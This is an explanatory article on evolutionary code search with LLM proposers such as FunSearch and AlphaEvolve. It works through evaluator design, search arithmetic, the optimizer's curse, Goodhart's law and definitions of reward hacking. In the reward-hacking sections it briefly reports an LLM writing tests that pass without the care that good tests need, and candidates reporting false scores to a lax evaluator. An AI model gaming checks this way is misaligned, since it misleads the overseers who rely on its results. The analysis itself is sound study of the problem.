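# Evaluators in evolutionary code search: why they must be fast and automatic, and how their design decides what is optimised

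## How evolutionary code search works

Evolutionary code search finds computer programs by changing existing ones, testing every changed version automatically and building on the versions that test well. The method dates back to the 1980s, in a field later named genetic programming. It drew new attention from 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind replaced random changes with proposals from a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text and code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the best-known LLM-based system. The paper reports that the system improved on the best known constructions in about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems and found a scheduling rule that Google now uses across its data centres.

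The evaluator is code that runs each new program (a candidate), checks that its output is valid and returns one or more scores, all without human review. These scores largely determine which candidates the search builds on. The evaluator has to be fast and automatic because most changes to a program don't improve it, so the search must test a great many. Its scores also have to reflect the intended result, because the search favours whatever programs score well.

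### The loop

A search starts from a seed, a complete program that does the task, usually badly. In AlphaEvolve the seed may consist of one-line functions that return constants. The user marks the parts of the code that the search may change, and the rest stays fixed. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, which got better results when the fixed part already held the skeleton of an algorithm. One of its problems was to find the largest "cap set", a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. The skeleton for this problem starts with an empty set and keeps adding the permitted vector with the highest priority. The search changes only the function that assigns priorities, which in the seed gives every vector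 the same priority.

In each round, the program database supplies a parent, often with a few other good programs. The variation step turns these into a candidate. The evaluator runs the candidate on chosen inputs and scores the output. FunSearch discards a candidate if it crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or produces invalid output. The others go into the database with their scores and can serve as parents in later rounds. Novikov and colleagues write out the whole cycle in six lines of pseudocode, which the system repeats until the user stops it or the computing budget runs out.

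Reusing earlier candidates helps the search. Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the LLM the same initial program every time. On two mathematical tasks, with three runs of each set-up, this version did worse than the full system with the same amount of computing.

The database must also hold a variety of programs. If it kept only the top scorer and its offspring, it would soon fill with near-copies of one program, and the search would stall once no small change to that program improved its score. FunSearch avoids this by using islands, separate populations that all start from the seed and develop independently. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each of them from the top program of a surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into a grid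 by their traits and keeps the best one in each cell, so a program with a middling score can survive if it is the best in its cell. Success still depends heavily on luck. Of 140 FunSearch experiments on cap sets in eight dimensions, only four found the record set of 512 vectors.

### Where the candidates come from

Genetic programming changes programs at random. Nichael Cramer published an early version in 1985, and Langdon describes in *Genetic Programming entries for Nichael Lynn Cramer* how Cramer came to represent programs as trees. Cramer's first language wrote a program as a list of statements, which worked poorly with crossover, the exchange of parts between two parent programs. His second language nested the statements inside one another, so that crossover could swap whole branches. For example, swapping (y + 2) and (x − 1) between x × (y + 2) and (x − 1) × y gives x × (x − 1) and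 (y + 2) × y, both of which still run. Mutation, a random change to a single program, could change only the outer ends of the tree. Cramer used these methods to evolve a program for multiplication. John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) and his later work made the approach widespread.

An LLM's changes differ from random edits because the model has learned common patterns in human-written code. FunSearch gives the model a prompt containing two earlier programs, in order of increasing score, and the header of a third, and the model writes the body. AlphaEvolve gives its models a parent program, other past programs and their scores, and the models return edits that each specify a block of code to find and its replacement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that such proposals are more effective than random edits and spare the user from designing mutation rules for every new problem.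 The model can still propose nonsense, which the evaluator has to catch.

### An evaluator in full: 26 circles in a square

One small geometry problem has become a standard exercise for these systems. Sharma, in *OpenEvolve*, a presentation of an open-source system of the same type, states it in four conditions: there are exactly 26 circles, each lies entirely inside a square of side 1, no two overlap, and the sum of their radii should be as large as possible. The candidate is a program and not itself a packing. When it runs, it returns a list of centres and radii. With the inequalities that *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives for the task, an evaluator works through these steps:

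1. Run the candidate under a time limit, and reject it if it crashes or overruns. In *Helix* (2026) the limit is one minute, and a candidate that exceeds it scores 0.
2. Count the circles, and reject the candidate unless there are exactly 26.
3. For every circle i, with centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, check that rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ. A circle that fails crosses an edge of the square, and the evaluator rejects the candidate.
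4. For every pair of circles i and j, check that √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ. A pair that fails overlaps, and the evaluator rejects the candidate.
5. Otherwise add up the 26 radii and return the total as the score.

The edge checks come to 104 comparisons and the overlap checks to 325, which take a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

One candidate places 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid, which fills the square from edge to edge, and puts the last circle in the gap between four of them. The gap has room for a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, so the evaluator returns 2.5414, the sum of the radii. Enlarging the small circle's radius to 0.05 would raise the sum to 2.55, but the evaluator rejects this candidate because the small circle would overlap its neighbours. Their centres are only about 0.1414 from its own, while the two radii add up to 0.15. Without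 the overlap check, the invalid packing would outscore the valid one and become a likely parent. This is a simple example of a scorer exploit, a high score earned through a flaw in the evaluator.

Even a circle-packing evaluator requires design decisions. In a good packing many circles touch, which makes the two sides of the non-overlap inequality equal. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can then make a valid contact count as an overlap, so evaluators often allow a small tolerance, whose size the programmer must choose. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints OpenEvolve's seed program, which returns the centres, the radii and its own figure for the sum of the radii. An evaluator should calculate the sum itself, because the program's figure could be wrong.

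The same seed is a crude starting point. It puts a large circle in the middle, eight around it and sixteen more in an outer ring. That accounts for 25 circles, and the comments in the code do not mention the last one. The seed limits each radius to the distance from the circle's centre to the nearest edge, then goes through the pairs and shrinks both circles in proportion wherever two overlap. If two circles have radii of 0.3 and 0.2 and their centres are 0.4 apart, the routine multiplies both radii by 0.8. Shrinking a circle cannot create a new overlap, so a program that keeps this routine should pass the geometric checks. The evaluator still needs those checks because a later candidate may compute its radii differently.

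For this problem, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358. The higher score means that AlphaEvolve found a valid arrangement with a total larger by 0.0018, or about 0.07 per cent. It does not mean that the arrangement is the best possible, and better ones have been found. In August 2026, Packomania's table of records, *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, listed 2.635983 for 26 circles. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Novikov and colleagues took the starting figure from Erich Friedman's online collection of packings, which, as Packomania points out, gives only three decimal places and no coordinates. The fourth decimal place in 2.6340 is therefore unknown, and the true margin may differ from 0.0018 by several ten-thousandths.

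### Goal, evaluator and selection rule

In evolutionary code search, the goal is what people want, the evaluator is code that gives each program a numerical score for some part of that goal, and the selection rule uses the scores to choose which programs become parents. Discussions of these systems often fail to distinguish the three.

Even in the circle problem, the evaluator can miss part of what the user wants. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) prints the instructions that OpenEvolve gives its language model. They request a large sum of radii and also an explicit constructor, a program that puts each circle in a specific position, rather than an iterative search algorithm. None of the five steps above tests for a constructor, so a candidate that spends its time limit searching and then returns a valid packing gets the full score. *Escher-Loop* (2026), which also scores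 valid arrangements by the sum of the radii, prints a program that is described at the top as "Constructor-based circle packing" but has later comments marking out a search in several phases. This makes no difference to somebody who wants only the packing. Somebody who wanted a readable geometric rule would have to make the evaluator test for one, because the prompt influences only what the model proposes.

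The gap between the score and the goal is wider when the goal is practical. Google wanted to waste less capacity in its data centres, where a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of the workload, so its score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Novikov and colleagues therefore also tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had never used. After deployment, they measured how much capacity it recovered, which averaged 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. This measurement tests the goal far more directly than the simulator could.

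Selection is a separate choice again. FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input into clusters, and picks cluster i, with average score sᵢ, with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

where the number T, the temperature, sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. Suppose that two clusters score 2.60 and 2.50. At T = 0.1 the better one is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent; at T = 0.01 it is about 22,000 times as likely, and the other has practically no descendants. FunSearch lowers T step by step as an island fills up, then sets it back to its starting value. Within a cluster it also favours shorter programs, although length plays no part in the evaluator's score.

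Two searches with the same evaluator can produce quite different programs if their selection rules differ. When a search gives poor results, it helps to know whether the selection rule or the evaluator is the cause. If the search gets stuck on variants of one idea, a selection rule that keeps more variety may help. If it returns useless programs that score well, the problem is in the evaluator. A new selection rule will not fix this, because the rule has no information about what people wanted beyond the evaluator's scores.

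### Which problems suit the method

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the problems suited to evolutionary code search as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". Their standard example is NP-complete optimisation problems. A computer can quickly measure how good a proposed solution is, but most computer scientists believe there is no quick way to find the best one. Circle packing is similar. A computer can check whether an arrangement of 26 circles is valid with a few hundred comparisons, but the record for 26 circles changed again in July 2026.

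Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that, besides a quick check, FunSearch works best with a score that registers partial improvement and a program in which the user can isolate one part for the search to change. In 2023 they placed the search for mathematical proofs outside FunSearch's range because it lacks such a score. Software can check a formal proof automatically, but a result of right or wrong doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They contrast this with MAX-SAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of logical conditions and the number satisfied provides a graded score.

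The method is poorly suited to problems where each attempt needs a manual experiment, as in a chemistry laboratory, or a person's judgement, as with the quality of an essay. FunSearch drew about a million samples from its language model for its published results, too many for any laboratory or panel of readers to evaluate. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples, but Novikov and colleagues still name the need for an automated evaluator as its main limitation. They let a second LLM grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity, but had not optimised the system for such judgements.

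Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes the method as applicable to any problem whose solution can be written as an algorithm and verified automatically, and it mentions materials science and drug discovery as prospects. The white paper is more cautious, noting that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. Whether the method applies depends on the available test rather than the subject. A chemist with a good simulator can run such a search, but it will optimise the simulator's output, and the chemist still has to test whether the real substance behaves the same way.

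## What the arithmetic of generate and test implies

Simple arithmetic gives the number of candidates an evolutionary code search must generate and test, and a rough idea of how far to trust the best-scoring one when the evaluator makes mistakes.

### The cost of one improvement

The hit rate p is the share of candidates that are real improvements on their parents. If every candidate has the same chance p, independently of the others, the search needs 1/p candidates on average to find one improvement. At a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, the average is 1,000 candidates, but luck matters a good deal. Half of all searches succeed within 693 candidates, while one in twenty needs about 3,000 or more. If a candidate costs g to generate and e to evaluate, one improvement costs on average

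(g + e) / p.

Suppose a search needs a million evaluations, roughly the number of samples FunSearch drew from its language model, and 150 machines share the work. Each machine then runs about 6,667 evaluations. The search takes 1.9 hours if each evaluation takes one second, 93 days if each takes 20 minutes, and 18 years if each takes a day.

A faster evaluator saves much time only while evaluation takes up a large part of the total. If a language model takes 10 seconds to write a candidate, cutting the evaluation from one second to a tenth of a second reduces the time per improvement by only 8 per cent. Slow proposals can still save time overall if they succeed more often. Suppose that random edits take no noticeable time and succeed once in 10,000 attempts, while the model's proposals take 10 seconds each and succeed once in 100. With a one-second evaluator, the random edits need 10,000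 seconds per improvement and the model needs 1,100. With an evaluator that takes a thousandth of a second, the random edits need 10 seconds and the model still needs 1,000. The two methods break even at about a tenth of a second per evaluation, if a second of either kind of computing costs the same.

Jimeno Yepes and Barnard (2025), in *Evolutionary thoughts*, measured how population size affects the search on small problems. In their hardest task, a program had to sort a list of digits in ascending or descending order, inferring the direction from examples. They ran the search ten times for each population size, with 1,500 rounds per run. With 300 programs in the population, the final program put an average of 62 per cent of the digits in unseen lists in the right place. The figure was 82 per cent with 1,000 programs and 97 per cent with 30,000. With 300,000 programs, all ten runs ended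 in a perfect sorter. For the easier task of counting the elements of a list, 300 programs were enough. Jimeno Yepes and Barnard cite the gains from larger populations to support writing a fast evaluator in C++, because the usual Python tools become very slow with large populations.

Better candidates had part of the same effect. When Jimeno Yepes and Barnard added 30 programs written by an LLM to the starting population of 300, accuracy on the sorting task rose from 62 to 77 per cent. It reached 83 per cent when the model also revised the best program in every round. But in a population of 3,000, the 30 added programs brought no gain. Results varied widely between runs, so ten runs per setting give only rough estimates of these effects.

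### Successive improvements take time

More machines shorten the wait for the next improvement, but only up to a point. Suppose that W machines each test one change to the current best program, all at the same time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^W, so the search needs on average

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^W)

rounds per improvement. This number can never fall below one. If the goal lies 50 improvements away and each of them builds on the one before, the search takes at least 50 rounds with any number of machines. The table gives the average duration for a hit rate of 1 in 1,000 and an evaluation that takes one day.

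| Machines | Days for 50 successive improvements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 150 | 359 |
| 1,000 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 50 |

The first 150 machines are almost fully useful. Beyond a few thousand, extra machines mostly find further improvements on the same parent in the same round. Only faster evaluation lowers the minimum time, which is 50 days at one day per evaluation, about 17 hours at 20 minutes and 50 seconds at one second. Extra machines can also speed up each evaluation if the evaluator can divide its work. An evaluator that runs each program on 100 separate inputs can use 100 machines and finish in roughly the time the slowest input takes.

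The minimum also depends on how strictly the improvements must follow one another. Ten machines may find ten different improvements on one parent, and crossover or a prompt containing several programs may then combine some of them in a single step. Jimeno Yepes and Barnard did something similar when they started a new run from the best program of each of ten separate runs. They report that accuracy rose considerably in every setting.

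### Cheap tests first

An evaluation cascade is a sequence of tests from cheap to costly, in which a candidate advances only if it passes the test before. Let the three stages of a cascade cost c₁, c₂ and c₃, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of candidates that pass the first and the second stage. The average cost of evaluating one candidate is then

c₁ + q₁·c₂ + q₁·q₂·c₃.

If an evaluator runs three tests in sequence, taking 1, 100 and 10,000 seconds, and a tenth of the candidates pass each test and go on to the next, the average time per candidate is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 seconds. Running all three tests on every candidate would take 10,101 seconds each, about 91 times as long.

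Filters also reject good candidates. If each of the two filters wrongly rejects a fifth of the real improvements, and the errors are independent, 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) survive both. The search must then generate more candidates to find the same number of improvements, which raises the effective time from 111 to about 173 seconds. The cascade is still 58 times faster than full testing.

A filter can also do more harm than good. Suppose that the later stages cost C per candidate, and that a new filter costs c, passes a share q of all candidates and keeps a share r of the real improvements. The filter lowers the cost per improvement only if c + q·C is less than r·C, or

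c / C < r − q.

A filter that passes nine candidates in ten and loses a fifth of the improvements fails this test even if it takes no time to run. The losses are also more serious when they are concentrated in one kind of program. If the first stage times programs on small inputs, it may reject nearly every algorithm that is slow on small inputs and fast on large ones. The search will then rarely build on such algorithms, even if the filter still keeps 80 per cent of improvements overall.

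A cascade doesn't speed up a chain of successive improvements either. A candidate that passes every stage still takes 10,101 seconds, so 50 improvements in a row take almost six days if each must finish the cascade before becoming a parent. A search can let candidates become parents after an earlier stage, but it then builds on programs that have passed only the faster tests.

### False acceptances

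Now suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 is a real improvement and that the evaluator accepts all of these, but also wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the others. That sounds like an accurate evaluator. Out of a million candidates it accepts 100 real improvements and about 1,000 others, so only 9 per cent of the accepted candidates are real. With f for the rate of wrong acceptance, the share of real improvements among accepted candidates is

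p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

The same effect occurs in medical screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even if the test is good. For half of the accepted candidates to be real, the false positive rate f must be about as small as the hit rate p. An evaluator therefore needs a far lower false positive rate when the hit rate is 1 in 10,000 than when it is 1 in 10.

Running the search for longer leaves the share of accepted candidates that are real at 9 per cent. A better source of candidates raises it. At a hit rate of 1 in 100 and with the same evaluator, 91 per cent of accepted candidates are real, assuming the better source is no better at finding the evaluator's gaps. A second test can also help, but not if it has the same gaps as the first. If it also wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the first test's, only about one of the 1,000 false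 acceptances survives, and 99 per cent of the remaining candidates are real.

Errors also accumulate over successive steps. When 91 per cent of acceptances are real, the chance that ten in a row are all real is about 39 per cent.

### The best score is usually too high

Many evaluators return a measurement, such as a running time, that varies a little from one run to the next. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as its parent, and the scores differ only by normally distributed random errors. The highest of 100 scores will be, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of 10,000 will be 3.9 above it. If a timing test has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the best of 10,000 equally fast programs will seem about 3.9 per cent faster than it is.

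These figures follow from the distribution of the maximum of n independent scores. If F(x) is the chance that one score lies below x, the chance that all n do is F(x)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. The expected maximum therefore keeps rising, but slowly. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises it by only about one standard deviation.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero, the chosen alternative will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an alternative is more likely to rank first when its error is in its favour.

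Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for a true value and V for its estimate, let w be the alternative with the highest estimate, and let t be the one that is truly best. Then

V(w) − v(w) ≥ V(w) − v(t) ≥ V(t) − v(t).

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds v(t), and the right one holds because no estimate exceeds V(w). The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first term, the amount by which the winner's estimate is too high, averages zero or more.

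Real differences between the alternatives reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler calculated that with three equally good alternatives, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54. The original article overstated this reduction, giving a figure of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in the simulation.

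Errors that all alternatives share do not affect the choice. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good alternatives, each with an estimate that is either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the winner then looks better than it is. If the errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. In code search, a simulator that adds the same amount to every score therefore does not change the ranking.

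A noisy evaluator can still lead to good programs. Suppose that the candidates' true quality and the errors in their scores are independent and normal, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score among 100 candidates is then about 3.5 on average, and among 10,000 it is about 5.4. On average, half of each winning score is quality and half is error, so the extra attempts raise the winner's true quality from about 1.8 to 2.7 and increase the error in its score by the same amount.

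Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian statistics to correct the estimates, by combining each one with what the analyst believed beforehand. In the example just given, the correction halves every score, which gives a realistic figure for the winner but leaves the same candidate in first place. The ranking changes only if some scores are more reliable than others, for instance because the evaluator tested some programs on more inputs.

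Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may not know the probabilities this correction needs. He proposes setting a minimum requirement and choosing the alternative that could tolerate the largest error and still meet it. Suppose a new program must be at least 10 per cent faster than the old one. One candidate measures 20 per cent faster with a typical error of 5 points, and another measures 16 per cent faster with a typical error of 2 points. The first exceeds the requirement by two typical errors and the second by three, so Ben-Haim would choose the second.

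Code search often allows a simpler remedy, a held-out test on inputs that the search never sees. If the errors on those inputs are independent of the errors in the original score, selection no longer inflates the winner's result there. Such tests show that the inflation doesn't always grow with the size of the search. In the sorting task of Jimeno Yepes and Barnard, the best programs from populations of 300 scored 69 per cent on the examples used for selection and 62 per cent on unseen ones. For populations of 3,000 the figures were 93 and 89 per cent, and for 300,000 both were 100. The larger searches found programs that sort correctly, and the score of a program that is right on every list can't be inflated by error.

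### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse concerns random errors around a score that is right on average. Many evaluators also have systematic errors, because they measure a proxy for the goal. The resulting problem is popularly known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms.

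In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. This is the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayesian statistics. Both can be right, because the Bayesian correction corrects the estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't recover the better candidate that the noise may have pushed into second place.

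In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the proxy no longer predicts the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings predict damage well on ordinary days but badly in the worst storms. A data-centre simulator could fail similarly if its designers checked it only against ordinary scheduling rules and the search found a very unusual one. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour can be sharp and come without warning.

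Selection alone is enough to produce these two variants, and Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as one form of it. The causal variant involves an action that changes the relationship between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises a pupil's marks without teaching the pupil anything. A candidate does much the same when it reports a false sum of radii to an evaluator that doesn't check it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a software example in which an LLM asked to add tests writes ones that pass without the careful work that usually accompanies good tests.

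The adversarial variant requires an agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Random mutation has no goals, so this variant doesn't apply to classical genetic programming. It may partly apply when the candidates come from a model trained with rewards for passing tests.

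The harm from selection depends on how large the rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the proxy further is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare.

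*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error are both normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising as the required score rises. Within the selected group, however, the score becomes less and less informative about which candidate is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In their other example, very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal and tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected goal then falls towards zero as the required score rises. With one choice of parameters, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to about a quarter.

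Scorer exploits resemble these very large errors. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit and that every exploit outscores every legitimate candidate. A search with 100 candidates then has a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one exploit. With 10,000 candidates, the chance is above 99.99 per cent, and an exploit will almost certainly rank first. If only 1 candidate in a million is an exploit, a search of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of producing one, while a search of a million has a 63 per cent chance. An evaluator that is safe for a small search may therefore be unsafe for a large one.

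### Hackable scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of when optimising a proxy could go wrong. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from numerical rewards. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average and J₂(π) its proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

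J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In code search, the candidates correspond to the policies and the evaluator's score corresponds to the proxy. The circle-packing evaluator without an overlap check is hackable because it ranks an invalid packing above a valid one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a set of clean rooms above one that the owner values more. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Small differences in value can also matter. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, counting clean rooms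 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting is hackable, because it ranks the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. An evaluator can therefore leave things out safely, but only if they matter little enough compared with what it includes.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. If the set is finite and its policies do not all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that does neither. The finite case is closer to code search, where the evaluator compares individual programs and their number is finite if their length is limited. This is only an analogy, because the proofs concern reinforcement learning. The proofs also do not guarantee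 that a particular unhackable proxy is quick to compute.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including a pair that no search would ever find. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

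*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining a hackable proxy relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In code search, the seed program could serve as the reference, and the test would be whether the winning program does the real job worse than the seed. People can often check this, whereas nobody can compare every pair of possible programs.

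### The no-free-lunch theorem

An evaluator can be fast and free of gaps and still give the search nothing to work with. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general result about this. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Let f be a function that assigns a score to every candidate, and let d be the sequence of scores that a search obtains from m different candidates. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

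Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible functions f. Averaged over all problems, every method has the same chance of obtaining any given sequence of scores.

An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. Suppose the search tests A and gets a 1. Four functions remain, and B scores 1 in two of them, as does C, so the result for A does not help the search choose which to test next. Whatever rule the search follows, testing two different candidates finds a score of 1 under six of the eight functions. Averaged over all eight, a search that builds on its worst candidates therefore does as well as one that builds on its best.

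Real problems are not an average over all possible functions, most of which look like random noise. In many programming tasks, a small change to a good program gives another fairly good program more often than chance would predict, and evolutionary search depends on this. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure alone is not enough, because the search method has to match it. In their view, years of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, have produced methods that match the instances people care about. An LLM's knowledge of human-written code may provide a similar match for ordinary programming problems.

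The evaluator has to give the search information about the problem's structure. Suppose a candidate is a string of 20 binary digits and only one string is correct. If the evaluator reports only whether a string is correct, a search needs about 524,000 tests on average to find the right one among 1,048,576, and no method can do better. If the evaluator returns the number of correct digits, a search can flip one digit at a time, keep each flip that raises the score and finish within 21 tests. The goal and the candidates are the same in both cases, so the difference in the number of tests comes entirely from the score.

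The theorem gives no reason to doubt the value of a fast evaluator, because Wolpert and Macready count evaluations of different candidates and leave out measures such as elapsed time. It also allows some methods to do better than others on a given problem. It supports caution about benchmarks, since success on a few sample problems is weak evidence of success on others. Wolpert and Macready also suggest random search as a minimum standard. If a method does no better than random search on a given problem, there is little reason to think it suits that problem.

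### Limits of the calculations

The formulas assume a fixed hit rate, but improvements usually become harder to find as a program gets better. If the hit rate starts at 1 in 100 and halves after every improvement, ten improvements take 102,300 candidates on average, compared with 1,000 at a constant rate. Using an average hit rate is also risky. If half of all problems have a hit rate of 1 in 100 and half have 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a wait of 198 candidates at the average rate. The true average wait is 5,050, because the hard problems account for nearly all of the waiting.

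The cascade figure of 64 per cent assumes that the two filters make errors independently. The share of real improvements that survives rises to 80 per cent if both filters reject the same fifth of them, and falls to 60 per cent if they reject entirely different fifths.

Candidates in an evolutionary search are also related, which can make the optimizer's curse weaker than the formula predicts. Suppose 10,000 candidates fall into 100 families of near-copies, and all members of a family have the same error. There are then only 100 independent errors, so the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations instead of 3.9.

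The false-acceptance formula is based on wrong acceptances being independent, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. But an accepted scorer exploit becomes a parent, and its offspring may inherit the code that produced the false score. Wrong acceptances can then become far more common, and the share of real improvements among accepted candidates can fall well below 9 per cent.

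## Counting what mutation does to programs

The calculations above take the hit rate as given. To measure it, researchers make many mutated versions of a program and count how many break, how many behave as before and how many are better. Most counts cover only the first two outcomes. An ordinary test suite returns a pass or a fail, so a program that already passes can't score higher.

### An early search that did worse than chance

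In 1958, IBM's research journal published Friedberg's account of an experiment in getting a computer to write its own programs. His procedure ran many programs and, for each position in a program, chose the instruction that had most often been part of a successful run. He reported limited success. On one of the simplest tasks, the procedure failed several hundred thousand times before its first success.

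One of the machine's tasks was to combine two bits with a logical AND and store the answer in a given place, using a program of 64 instructions. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) estimated that the machine took about 1,000 times as long to learn such tasks as purely random programs would need. In *A learning machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) revised the procedure and gave it some useful instructions to start with. By Minsky's account, the revised version was only a little worse than chance. Friedberg and his colleagues still saw evidence that the learning mechanism worked. Minsky disagreed, because the revisions mostly made each change to the program larger, which brings a search closer to random guessing.

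Minsky's explanation was that a small change to a program usually makes either no difference to its performance or a very large one. In a program that already works, a very large difference is nearly always for the worse. He compared the stretches where performance stays the same to mesas, which are flat-topped hills. A search that changes one instruction at a time wanders among programs with the same score, so the scores can't guide it.

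He also blamed how the procedure assigned credit. An instruction that loads a bit is useful only if a later instruction uses that bit, so success counts for single instructions provide little information. The same difficulty makes larger tasks take far more attempts. If one task takes 300,000 random attempts, a program that must do two such tasks, with no credit for doing only one, takes about 90 billion.

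### How many edits leave a program working

Minsky gave no figures for his claim about small changes. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured the effects of such changes on 22 programs written by people, with more than 150,000 lines of C and 23,151 tests in total. The programs included everyday tools such as grep and bzip2, web servers and four short sorting programs. The researchers made three kinds of random edit: copying a statement to another place, deleting a statement and swapping two statements. They also applied these edits to the assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces.

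For each program, they made at least 200 versions with each type of edit, one edit per version, and ran the program's tests on all of them. They edited only code that the tests execute, because changes elsewhere could not affect the result. They counted versions that compiled to identical code as one.

On average, 36.8 per cent of the edited versions still passed every test. Schulte and colleagues call these versions neutral. The average was 33.9 per cent for edits to source code and 39.6 per cent for edits to assembly code, and no program fell below 21.2 per cent. The other 63 per cent of versions failed to compile, crashed or failed at least one test. The study has no category for improvements because every original program already passed all its tests.

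The source-code figures for 11 of the 14 larger programs are oddly close, all between 33.0 and 33.4 per cent. With about 600 edits per program, chance alone should move each figure by about two percentage points, and nothing in the described method explains the agreement. The assembly figures vary much more, from 21.2 to 90.4 per cent.

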